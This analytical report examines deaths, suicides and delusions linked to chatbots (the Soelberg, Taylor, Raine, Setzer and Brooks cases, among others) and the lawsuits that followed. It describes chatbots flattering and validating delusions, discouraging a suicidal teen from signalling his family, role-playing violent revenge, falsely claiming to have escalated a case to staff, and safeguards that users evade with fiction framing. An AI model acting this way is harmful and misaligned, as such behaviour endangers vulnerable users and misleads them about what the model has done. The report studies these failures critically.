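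The public chats contain no discussion of killing Adams, according to the Associated Press's report on the complaint. Courthouse News's summary says the complaint alleges that Soelberg killed himself at the AI's behest, hoping to reunite with the chatbot in an afterlife. Soelberg did write about such a reunion and ChatGPT went along with it, but the public messages do not show ChatGPT telling him to kill himself. The rest of the log could settle this, but Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand it over.

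OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation", said it would review the filings, and described its work on training ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations. It could point to Soelberg's history to dispute that ChatGPT caused the deaths. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's own complaint describes him as mentally unstable before he encountered ChatGPT, at what it calls "the most dangerous possible moment" because OpenAI had just introduced a new version.

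People with persecutory delusions often suspect those they live with, and Soelberg might have turned on his mother without any chatbot. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who reviewed the chats for the Journal, saw themes in them that are common in psychosis. But a paranoid man usually has people around him who don't agree with him, and their doubt may slow him down. The chatbot agreed with Soelberg, was available all day, and retained his earlier suspicions. This probably made his beliefs about Adams firmer and more detailed. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether he would have killed her without it.

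A killing in Maine in February 2025 raises the same difficulty. A man in Readfield killed his wife, believing that she had become part machine, and a state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. This is testimony rather than an allegation, but such heavy use may be a sign of how ill he already was, and the figure does not show what ChatGPT wrote to him.

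### Alexander Taylor and "Juliet"

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, lived with his father Kent in Port St. Lucie, Florida. Police shot him dead on 25 April 2025. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times and Miles Klee of Rolling Stone published accounts that June, both based on interviews with Kent Taylor and on chat transcripts.

Alexander's father said his son had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March, Alexander began writing a novel with its help, and their conversations turned to whether AI could be conscious. He came to believe that a being called Juliet existed inside the program, and fell in love with her. When he asked Juliet to come out, ChatGPT answered that she could hear him. In April, he told his father that OpenAI had killed her.

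It isn't certain whether Alexander or ChatGPT first brought up Juliet's death. According to Kent Taylor, Juliet had told his son that she was dying, that it hurt, and that she wanted revenge. If the transcript confirms this, the chatbot contributed a motive for violence as well as the belief in Juliet. But Kent was repeating what his distraught son had told him, and Alexander could have asked for the scene or supplied most of it. The printed messages show that Alexander then threatened OpenAI's executives, and that ChatGPT replied with encouragement in the same violent, mystical style.

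On 25 April Kent told his son that the AI was an echo chamber. Alexander punched him. Kent called the police, and Alexander picked up a kitchen knife and said he would make them shoot him. Kent called again to warn that his son was mentally ill and to ask for officers with non-lethal weapons. While waiting outside, Alexander wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and asked to speak to Juliet. ChatGPT dropped the Juliet character only then, told him he was not alone and offered crisis resources. When the officers arrived, he ran at them and they fired.

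OpenAI told the Times that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and that the company was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally amplify harmful behaviour.

Juliet appeared and "died" over a period of weeks when Taylor was using the ordinary version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's notoriously sycophantic update to the model cannot account for those weeks, because the company finished releasing it on the day Taylor died.

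In the published messages, ChatGPT does not propose that Taylor attack the police. He raised that idea himself during a fight with his father, and people with his diagnoses also die in encounters with police when no chatbot is involved. The conversations seem to have caused his grief that week, but his death also depended on his illness, the quarrel and how the police responded.

### What the relatives tried

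At least two of the four families noticed the problem and argued, but neither changed the man's mind. Wongbandue's wife and daughter were right about the facts. Kent Taylor fairly described the AI as an echo chamber and was punched for it. By then each man had spent at least days, if not weeks, in conversations that had already given him an answer to the objection. A chatbot had allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign asset, and another had told Soelberg that his mother was protecting a surveillance device. A false belief about the nearest relative does more damage than one about the government, because it discredits the person most likely to contradict it.

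Calling the police did not reliably help either. Police in New Jersey had no grounds to detain a confused man who wanted to catch a train, and police in Florida killed a man whose father was trying to save him.

In three of the cases, the user was ill or impaired before the conversations with the chatbot. The records show no earlier illness or impairment for Gavalas, but they may be incomplete. The chats may therefore have been partly a symptom of existing illness, especially for Soelberg and Taylor.

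### Attackers who asked for information

Police have more often found that people used chatbots to look up practical information. According to the Las Vegas police, this is how ChatGPT was used by Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. There is no sign that he thought the chatbot was conscious or had given him a mission.

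Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounding several other people in a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. Chat logs show that he asked ChatGPT practical questions about carrying out an attack, some shortly before the shooting began, and that it answered. Lawyers for Morales's family said they believed the gunman had been in "constant communication" with ChatGPT. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026.

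OpenAI argues that its answers were factual and that a chatbot is not liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Because such facts are available elsewhere, the argument is fairly strong as a claim that the crime would have happened anyway, but it is weaker as a claim about responsibility. A search engine returns the same page to everyone, whereas a chatbot can process the earlier questions too, and together these can reveal a purpose that no single question does. A shop assistant who heard the questions one after another would probably become alarmed.

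The logs are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can move people to act. They better support the claim that the company had a chance to notice the danger, as in the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Most of the victims were children. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account after its monitoring flagged it for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". She opened a second account. Her messages reportedly contained scenarios of gun violence, but very little is publicly known about ChatGPT's replies, so it is impossible to say whether the chatbot gave her information, reinforced an intention or only provided a place to write out her fantasies. Public debate has focused almost entirely on whether OpenAI should have called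 the police.

### When a company tells the police

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and some thought it pointed to real violence. Managers decided not to contact the police because they judged that the activity did not amount to a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. OpenAI has acknowledged both the discussion and the decision.

The families' complaints describe a clearer warning. According to Edelson PC, which filed them, a specialised safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the leaders allegedly overruled the team. The law firm also says that about 12 employees identified an imminent risk. According to press reports, about 12 employees debated the question and only some of them reached that conclusion.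 Overruling a unanimous team of specialists is worse than settling a disagreement among them, and the internal messages should show which happened.

Two months after the ban, OpenAI published a version of its rule in *Helping people when they need it most*. The company said it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

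A demanding threshold is reasonable because an automatic filter can flag far more harmless people than attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in a million is preparing an attack, and that a filter catches nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other users. Among ten million users, it would flag nine attackers and about ten thousand other people, including novelists, gamers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Sending the police to all of them would do a great deal of harm, as the Taylor case suggests. But this argument applies mainly to the filter. By the time a dozen employees were debating one account, most of the sorting had been done, and a ban did little to contain a user who could sign up again.

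Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. They would have had eight months to act, but what they could have done depends on what the messages contained and what they already knew about her. The Canadian government acted as though a call might have prevented it. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, called the meeting disappointing and threatened to impose changes. OpenAI then said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed its guidelines on when to notify the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in April.

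Human reviewers can also wrongly restore an account. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that her former partner had used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her as part of a stalking campaign. She said OpenAI's system had flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed his account, and a human reviewer had reopened it. She reported him by name to OpenAI, which promised action but never followed up. Prosecutors later charged him with four felonies, and he was found unfit to stand trial.

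Google's part in the Gavalas case is less clear. The complaint, as quoted by CBS News, alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human intervened. AI Law Wiki lists 38 "sensitive query" flags on his account among the allegations. Both could be accurate if the system logged warnings but nobody acted on them, but AI Law Wiki has made other mistakes about the case. Gavalas's lawyer said in March that it was unclear whether his most alarming conversations had reached a human reviewer. A plan to cause mass casualties at an airport would surely have met OpenAI's published threshold if a reviewer at either company had read it and thought it was more than fiction.

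### Where the lawsuits and inquiries stand

Wongbandue's and Taylor's deaths became public through press reports rather than lawsuits. After the Reuters investigation, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Meta and six other companies the following month. Both inquiries focused on children, so they were unlikely to establish much about the case of Wongbandue, a confused man of 76.

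The other deaths have produced a tangle of civil cases:

| Case | Who is suing | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *Gavalas v. Google*, federal court in California | Gavalas's father | Google filed its reply in support of dismissal in July 2026; no ruling reported by December |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, state court in California | Adams's estate | On 3 February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven other ChatGPT cases and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over |
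| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court in California | Soelberg's estate | On 13 April 2026 a judge let it go ahead alongside the state case |
| Three Florida State University suits, federal court in Florida | Chabba's widow and others | By October 2026 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss them |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits, federal court in California | Victims' families | Filed on 29 April 2026 against OpenAI and Altman |

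Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also announced an investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting. On 1 June 2026 his office filed a *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) against OpenAI and Altman, the first of several lawsuits by states.

The companies rely mainly on legal arguments. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), whose description of a Florida man's suicide matches Gavalas, reports Google's contention that nobody can sue over a "hazard" consisting of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model. Google adds that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects the use of expressive tools such as Gemini. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. Chabba's widow replies that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct,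 according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

These arguments matter a great deal to the families but are little help in establishing cause. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to win. The ruling will therefore settle only whether the claim is worth hearing, and if Google succeeds, no court will determine who thought of the truck.

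In the two suits over the Soelberg deaths, the estates of the killer and his victim both blame ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the state one to run at the same time. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, Courthouse News reports. Having both estates on the same side is a drawback for establishing the truth, because only OpenAI, which also has the logs, gains much by dwelling on how ill Soelberg already was.

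Adams's estate opposed joining its case to the others, and so did the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to an earlier suit. OpenAI supported the move. The judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Superior Court of California, 2026) required the parties to keep negotiating over evidence they had already requested but barred them from filing motions about it during the pause, so the estate could not ask the state court in that period to make OpenAI produce the rest of Soelberg's conversations.

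## Suicides: what the transcripts contain and what the two sides claim

Jaswant Singh Chail lived, so psychiatrists could ask him what the chatbot's words had meant to him. After a suicide, the chat log is often the best evidence left, and families and companies draw opposite conclusions from it. The deaths of a Belgian man in 2023, Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025 have shaped this argument. All three had told a chatbot that they were thinking of dying.

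### The Belgian man and "Eliza"

The newspaper La Libre reported the Belgian death in March 2023, calling the man Pierre to protect his family. He was a researcher in his thirties with a wife and two young children. For about two years he had been growing more anxious about climate change. His widow said he had withdrawn from the people around him and come to think that only technology could prevent a catastrophe. His condition worried her, but she did not think he would have killed himself.

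He then talked intensively for six weeks with Eliza, a companion chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot shared only its name with Weizenbaum's program. It wrote to him as a jealous lover, told him that his wife and children were dead, and promised that he and it would be together in paradise. He offered to sacrifice himself if it would take care of the planet. At one point it asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. The published extracts contain no real attempt to dissuade him.

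In those extracts the bargain is Pierre's own idea, which suggests that the chatbot reinforced his aim rather than created it. But he needed someone to bargain with, and if the chatbot had told him plainly that it could not save the planet, his sacrifice would have lost its stated purpose.

His widow told La Libre that without the conversations he would still be alive. But he had been getting worse for two years and might have continued to do so without them. No public lawsuit followed, so nobody has tested her claim against the full log. One of Chai's founders acknowledged that the company had tuned its model to be more emotional and engaging. The company added a crisis message after the death, but Vice journalists who tried the app found that it would still discuss ways to die.

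### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, used Character.AI from April 2023 until he killed himself on 28 February 2024. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents saw him withdraw and his schoolwork suffer, but did not know why. He was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child. A therapist he saw five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist's diagnoses came months after he began using the app, so they don't show whether the conversations made him ill or he sought them out because he was becoming ill.

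When he mentioned killing himself, the chatbot once told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that on another occasion it asked if "he had a plan", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. A crisis counsellor would ask that too, but according to the complaint, when he said he was unsure his plan would work, the chatbot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it.

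On the last evening he wrote that he could come home to the character right away, and it asked him to. Those lines don't mention death, and a model continuing a love story would easily produce such a reply. But he had earlier written that the two of them could die together and be free, so he may have understood "home" to mean death. The earlier message may no longer have been in the text the model was working from.

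Setzer's parents had taken his phone away a few days before, after trouble at school, and he had written in his journal about how much he missed the character. The separation may have hurt him as much as any single reply from the chatbot. Character.AI also said that Setzer had used the app's editing feature to make some of the chatbot's messages sexually explicit. This claim does not concern the exchanges about suicide, but it means that a log from a companion app may contain "chatbot" messages that the user wrote.

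### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for difficult schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. Before the end of the year he was telling it he was thinking of suicide. He survived more than one attempt in March 2025 and killed himself on 11 April. His parents found the conversations when they searched his phone, and sued OpenAI that August.

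The company answered in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its contention that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The two sides disagree on almost every point that bears on cause:

| | His parents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | He was sociable and relied on his family, especially his brother | He had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years |
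| Help | ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and discouraged him from confiding in his mother | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| Information | ChatGPT gave him details of methods | He also got them from another AI platform and a website |
| Safeguards | OpenAI weakened them before releasing GPT-4o | He evaded them by presenting his questions as fiction, and broke the terms of use |
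| Other people | ChatGPT took the place of his family | He said that he had reached out to people and they had ignored him |

Most of these statements can be true together. As in the Gavalas case, referrals to a crisis line do not rule out harmful replies between them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If Adam wrote all of those messages, and 120 referrals each answered a different one, about 257 would have received no referral.

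The parents' most quoted figures are that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, partly because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than most users do. They also don't distinguish messages that encourage suicide from those that offer comfort or urge someone to call a suicide hotline.

His parents say ChatGPT helped him hide an injury from an attempt, told him that he did not owe them his survival, and helped with a suicide note. Late in March he wrote that he wanted to leave something out where his family would find it, so that somebody would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. He might not have left it out anyway, or his family might have missed it. But if the log confirms this exchange, it is the strongest evidence in any of the three cases that a reply changed what happened, because he had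 proposed a specific step towards rescue and the chatbot argued against it.

OpenAI's evidence of earlier illness comes largely from what Adam told ChatGPT. He may well have been telling the truth, in which case he was at serious risk before he started using it. The company also says he was taking a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's choice of excerpts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT gave him what Edelson called a pep talk and offered to write his suicide note.

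It is also disputed whose idea it was to present the questions as fiction. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that ChatGPT itself had told Adam it could discuss suicide for writing or world-building. If so, "circumvented" overstates Adam's role.

In Pierre's, Setzer's and Jonathan Gavalas's conversations, death came to be presented as a way of being with the chatbot. Adam had no such romance with ChatGPT, which gave him information and an audience for an aim that was his own.

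### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said they also fail because the software that decides whether to block a reply sometimes underestimates how serious the content is.

OpenAI did not explain the weakening in technical detail, but the way chatbots produce text suggests a likely cause. Training makes safe replies more probable but does not guarantee them. If a user writes about death for hours and the chatbot answers warmly each time, its next reply tends to continue that pattern. If the user says once that the questions are for a story, that can affect how the chatbot interprets every later message. A user who tries again after each refusal needs to get only one unsafe reply, which then stays in the conversation as a precedent for later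 replies.

The tests by Moore and colleagues support the admission, since models discouraged self-harm less often when the researchers gave them more of the earlier conversation. But length may not explain Adam's case. OpenAI was describing how safeguards weaken within one long conversation, while Adam used ChatGPT for seven months, and his parents say it was giving him details of methods by January. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI dropped a rule under which ChatGPT ended conversations about suicide, and told the model to assume that users meant well. If they are right, ChatGPT was following its instructions when it gave some of the harmful replies.

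The admission also came four months after Adam died, so by itself it does not establish what OpenAI knew in April 2025. According to the Daily Journal, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg explained in the federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks known to the company. The known risk of self-harm may differ from the known risk of harm to others.

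### The May 2025 ruling and the settlement

In October 2024 Garcia sued Google, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) and its two founders in a Florida federal court. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, it argued that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss such claims against media companies, including claims over the suicides of minors. One precedent was from 1988, when a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

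Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline. Courthouse News reports that she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared to hold that they were. She added the qualifier "at this stage", which headlines tended to leave out. According to MLex, she left the parties to argue the question with evidence. The Free Speech Center, which carried the Associated Press report, notes that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

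She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is a design flaw. A reply that encourages suicide is harder to classify, because it expresses an idea and is also produced by the app's design. Much of the later litigation depends on how courts classify such replies.

Critics thought the court's free-speech reasoning was thin. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes it as odd that the company could invoke its listeners' rights without claiming to be the publisher. The critics have a point, because a reader's interest in a text doesn't disappear when software wrote it, and the precedents the company cited deserved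 a fuller answer. But a record or a film is the same for everyone, whereas Setzer's chatbot was replying to a boy who had just told it he was thinking of killing himself.

In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms. As a result, no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and no judge or jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

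### Causation in the California cases

The Raines' suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) put the total at about two dozen suits in July and reported that lawyers expected 50 or more. There were 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No verdict had been reported.

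The families must still prove causation, however the dispute over speech and products is resolved. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation, case by case. Courts traditionally regarded suicide as a free act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, and much depends on whether the death was foreseeable.

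In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial or remote factor but not necessarily the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not by themselves defeat his parents' claim. But his parents have to show that he would probably have lived without ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI can use his history to argue that he would have died anyway. That history may also help his parents, because the more of it he told ChatGPT, the more foreseeable his death became.

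In the newest case, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026. His father makes an allegation that goes further than the Raines'. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it introduced existential ideas without being asked. When Mathias later wrote about suicide, it allegedly described an ancient philosopher's death admiringly. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" occurred 32 times over three sessions.

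If the log supports him, the chatbot came closer to giving a user the idea of suicide than in any of the other suicide cases, although introducing a boy to Stoicism is still far from doing that. Those two words are also ordinary in any discussion of ancient ethics. The date is at least as important, because Mathias died a year after Adam, when OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards. The company therefore cannot blame an old model.

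### The suits by nine states

State governments have brought claims that are easier to prove. In January 2026, Kentucky filed the first chatbot-harm suit by a state, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida's June suit against OpenAI alleged gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

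On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped to prepare. The suits therefore do not represent eight independent investigations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

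The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, and say the chatbot makes users dependent by agreeing with them and imitating feeling. Under consumer-protection law, a state seeking penalties can generally win by showing that the company misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A victory for the states would therefore be little evidence of what would have happened to Adam Raine without the chatbot.

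The states want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands go well beyond suicide. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentions requests to restrict development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would continue to improve them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it could still include a small number who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and the lawsuits are about those users.

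### What *Commonwealth v. Carter* adds

An American court has already held one person criminally responsible for another's suicide because of words sent from a distance. Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old in Massachusetts, killed himself in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and in another town, and they had communicated mostly by phone and text message. Roy suffered from depression and had attempted suicide before. Carter at first urged him to get help, but in his last weeks she pressed him to kill himself and reproached him for delaying.

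That night Roy broke off his suicide attempt, left the scene and spoke to Carter on the phone. She told him to go back, and then did not call the police or his family. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

The trial judge found that Roy had interrupted his own suicide attempt, and that Carter's instruction to return, followed by her failure to get help, caused his death. He did not treat the earlier weeks of messages as the legal cause. The high court, in an earlier decision allowing the prosecution to proceed, had reasoned that Roy would not have gone back without her pressure and instructions. The courts therefore considered what he would have done without her at the moment when he had visibly changed his mind, and did not have to decide whether he would have lived for years if he had never met her.

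This reasoning about cause does not depend on the speaker being human or physically present. A chatbot's words can also reach a person through a phone, and a log could show the same sequence of hesitation, instruction and return. Such a log would be better evidence than the prosecutors had against Carter. Nobody recorded the decisive call, so they relied on a message she later sent a friend.

None of the three chatbot cases is known to contain such a moment. The closest is ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam not to leave a sign for his family, but he died about two weeks later, and much else happened in between. Setzer's last exchange came shortly before his death, but the published lines do not show him drawing back first.

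The high court also rejected Carter's free-speech defence. It held that the First Amendment does not protect someone who recklessly pressures a vulnerable person into suicide, and distinguished this from discussing suicide in general or comforting someone with a terminal illness. That distinction would help a family whose chat log contains sustained pressure much more than a family whose relative used a chatbot that mostly listened, answered questions and agreed.

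Carter's state of mind is the hardest element to transfer to a chatbot case. Manslaughter by reckless conduct requires going ahead despite a grave danger that the person recognises or that any ordinary person would recognise. Carter knew Roy, knew what he was doing that night, and chose her words. Software cannot be a defendant, so a court has to look at the people who built and ran it. They made their decisions months earlier, for hundreds of millions of users, and most likely none of them had read any of Adam's conversations.

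A company's monitoring could narrow that gap. The *Carter* courts reasoned that someone who creates a danger to another person's life must take reasonable steps to reduce it, such as calling for help. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, yet Adam's parents say that nobody at the company did anything. A civil jury would have to find that a careful company would have acted on the warnings and that Adam would then probably have lived, but not that anyone at OpenAI was as reckless as Carter.

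## Long delusional conversations: transcripts and recovered users

Two men who developed false beliefs in long conversations with ChatGPT survived, and in 2025 they shared their logs with The New York Times. Allan Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and wrote to the authorities about it. Eugene Torres came to believe he lived in a simulation. Both can explain how they understood the replies, unlike the users who died in the suicide cases, whose chat logs lawyers argue over. But Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so he has a stake in how people read his log.

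### Allan Brooks and the number pi

Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, was 47 and had no known history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and talk through the end of his marriage. According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son on 6 May 2025 and asked ChatGPT about it that night.

ChatGPT first gave an ordinary, correct explanation of pi as the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it, and offered to draw a diagram. Brooks then said that describing nature with such mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from his case against OpenAI, quotes ChatGPT's reply calling this "incredibly insightful". When he suggested that numbers might change over time, ChatGPT compared him to some of the most advanced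 thinkers in physics and philosophy. They had exchanged only 36 messages since his question about pi, so the inflated claims did not depend on a very long conversation.

The idea of changing numbers was Brooks's own, but ChatGPT supplied most of what followed. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and proposed testing it on the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. It also guided him through running code. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell what the code did, so he relied on ChatGPT to explain the results.

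On 8 May ChatGPT told him the theory was worth patenting. When he asked what else the theory could be used for, ChatGPT suggested cryptography and soon claimed that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments.

Early on, Brooks had sent screenshots to four old friends for an outside opinion. Like ChatGPT, they encouraged him, but none of them seems to have been able to check the mathematics.

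### More than fifty requests for a reality check

Brooks doubted the theory from the start. In his complaint, he says that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was real, and that ChatGPT reassured him every time.

ChatGPT treated his doubts as further reasons to believe. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it said that questions like his made people uncomfortable because most are taught not to question foundations. When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, it answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education.

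On 13 May Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation, which was close to the truth. ChatGPT denied this and cited the code he had run and the frustration he had felt as proof that the work was real. Six days later he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT acknowledged that he had barely slept and that his claims looked wild from outside, but it explained away these warning signs by saying that his brother had not been there for the whole process and that Brooks was making a discovery.

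It did not help Brooks to keep asking ChatGPT, because the new answers he took as a second opinion mostly repeated the first. If each answer had an independent one-in-ten chance of telling him the truth, the probability of 50 reassurances in a row would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Either the chance of ChatGPT correcting him was much lower than one in ten, or the answers were not independent. Both are probably true, because ChatGPT wrote each answer as a continuation of a conversation that already contained the earlier reassurances.

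With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcript using automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement". According to Milton, however, the figure comes from a single conversation of just over 200 messages, while the whole transcript runs to more than a million words. Adler argued that OpenAI could have used its own tools to spot the trouble. That is plausible, but it depends on how often the classifiers would also flag the conversations of people who are fine.

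### What Brooks did, and what ended it

On 15 May, nine days after asking about pi, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies that their encryption was no longer safe. ChatGPT had urged him to contact them and prepared the documents he sent. He also wrote to cryptographers on LinkedIn, where he had, at ChatGPT's suggestion, described himself as an independent researcher.

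One expert sent Brooks some test puzzles and then stopped replying. Nobody else answered. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because the discoveries were so serious, and on 17 May it wrote that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". He started checking the street through his curtains and looking for agents when he took his son to school. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and hardly eating. At one point he wrote that he needed human help and had lost his mind, and ChatGPT responded with compliments.

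He consulted Gemini twice. The first time, he described the theory, and Gemini replied that if it were viable, his mind would be "almost unprecedented in human history". The answer was conditional, but it comforted him for a while, and ChatGPT endorsed it.

By 24 May ChatGPT was claiming to have decoded a signal from deep space. Brooks had contacted dozens of researchers about it, and again none had replied. He realised that his earlier question to Gemini had been leading, so he opened a new chat and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". For about half an hour he pasted each chatbot's answers into the other, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it had made it all up.

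The first consultation suggests that not every other chatbot would have caught the error immediately, but the complaint gives the opposite impression by mentioning only the second. Journalists at the Times also tested the second chatbot and found that it could slip into the same behaviour, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. It probably helped Brooks most that he asked a neutral question in a conversation without three weeks of praise in it, when the researchers' silence had already made him suspicious.

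ChatGPT's confession is weak evidence of what had gone wrong, although the complaint treats it as an acknowledgement by ChatGPT and even by OpenAI. The model generated it in the same way as its earlier claims, by continuing the conversation, and was still making false claims, such as telling Brooks that it had referred the case to people at OpenAI for review. Adler says ChatGPT had no means of doing so, and OpenAI has confirmed this.

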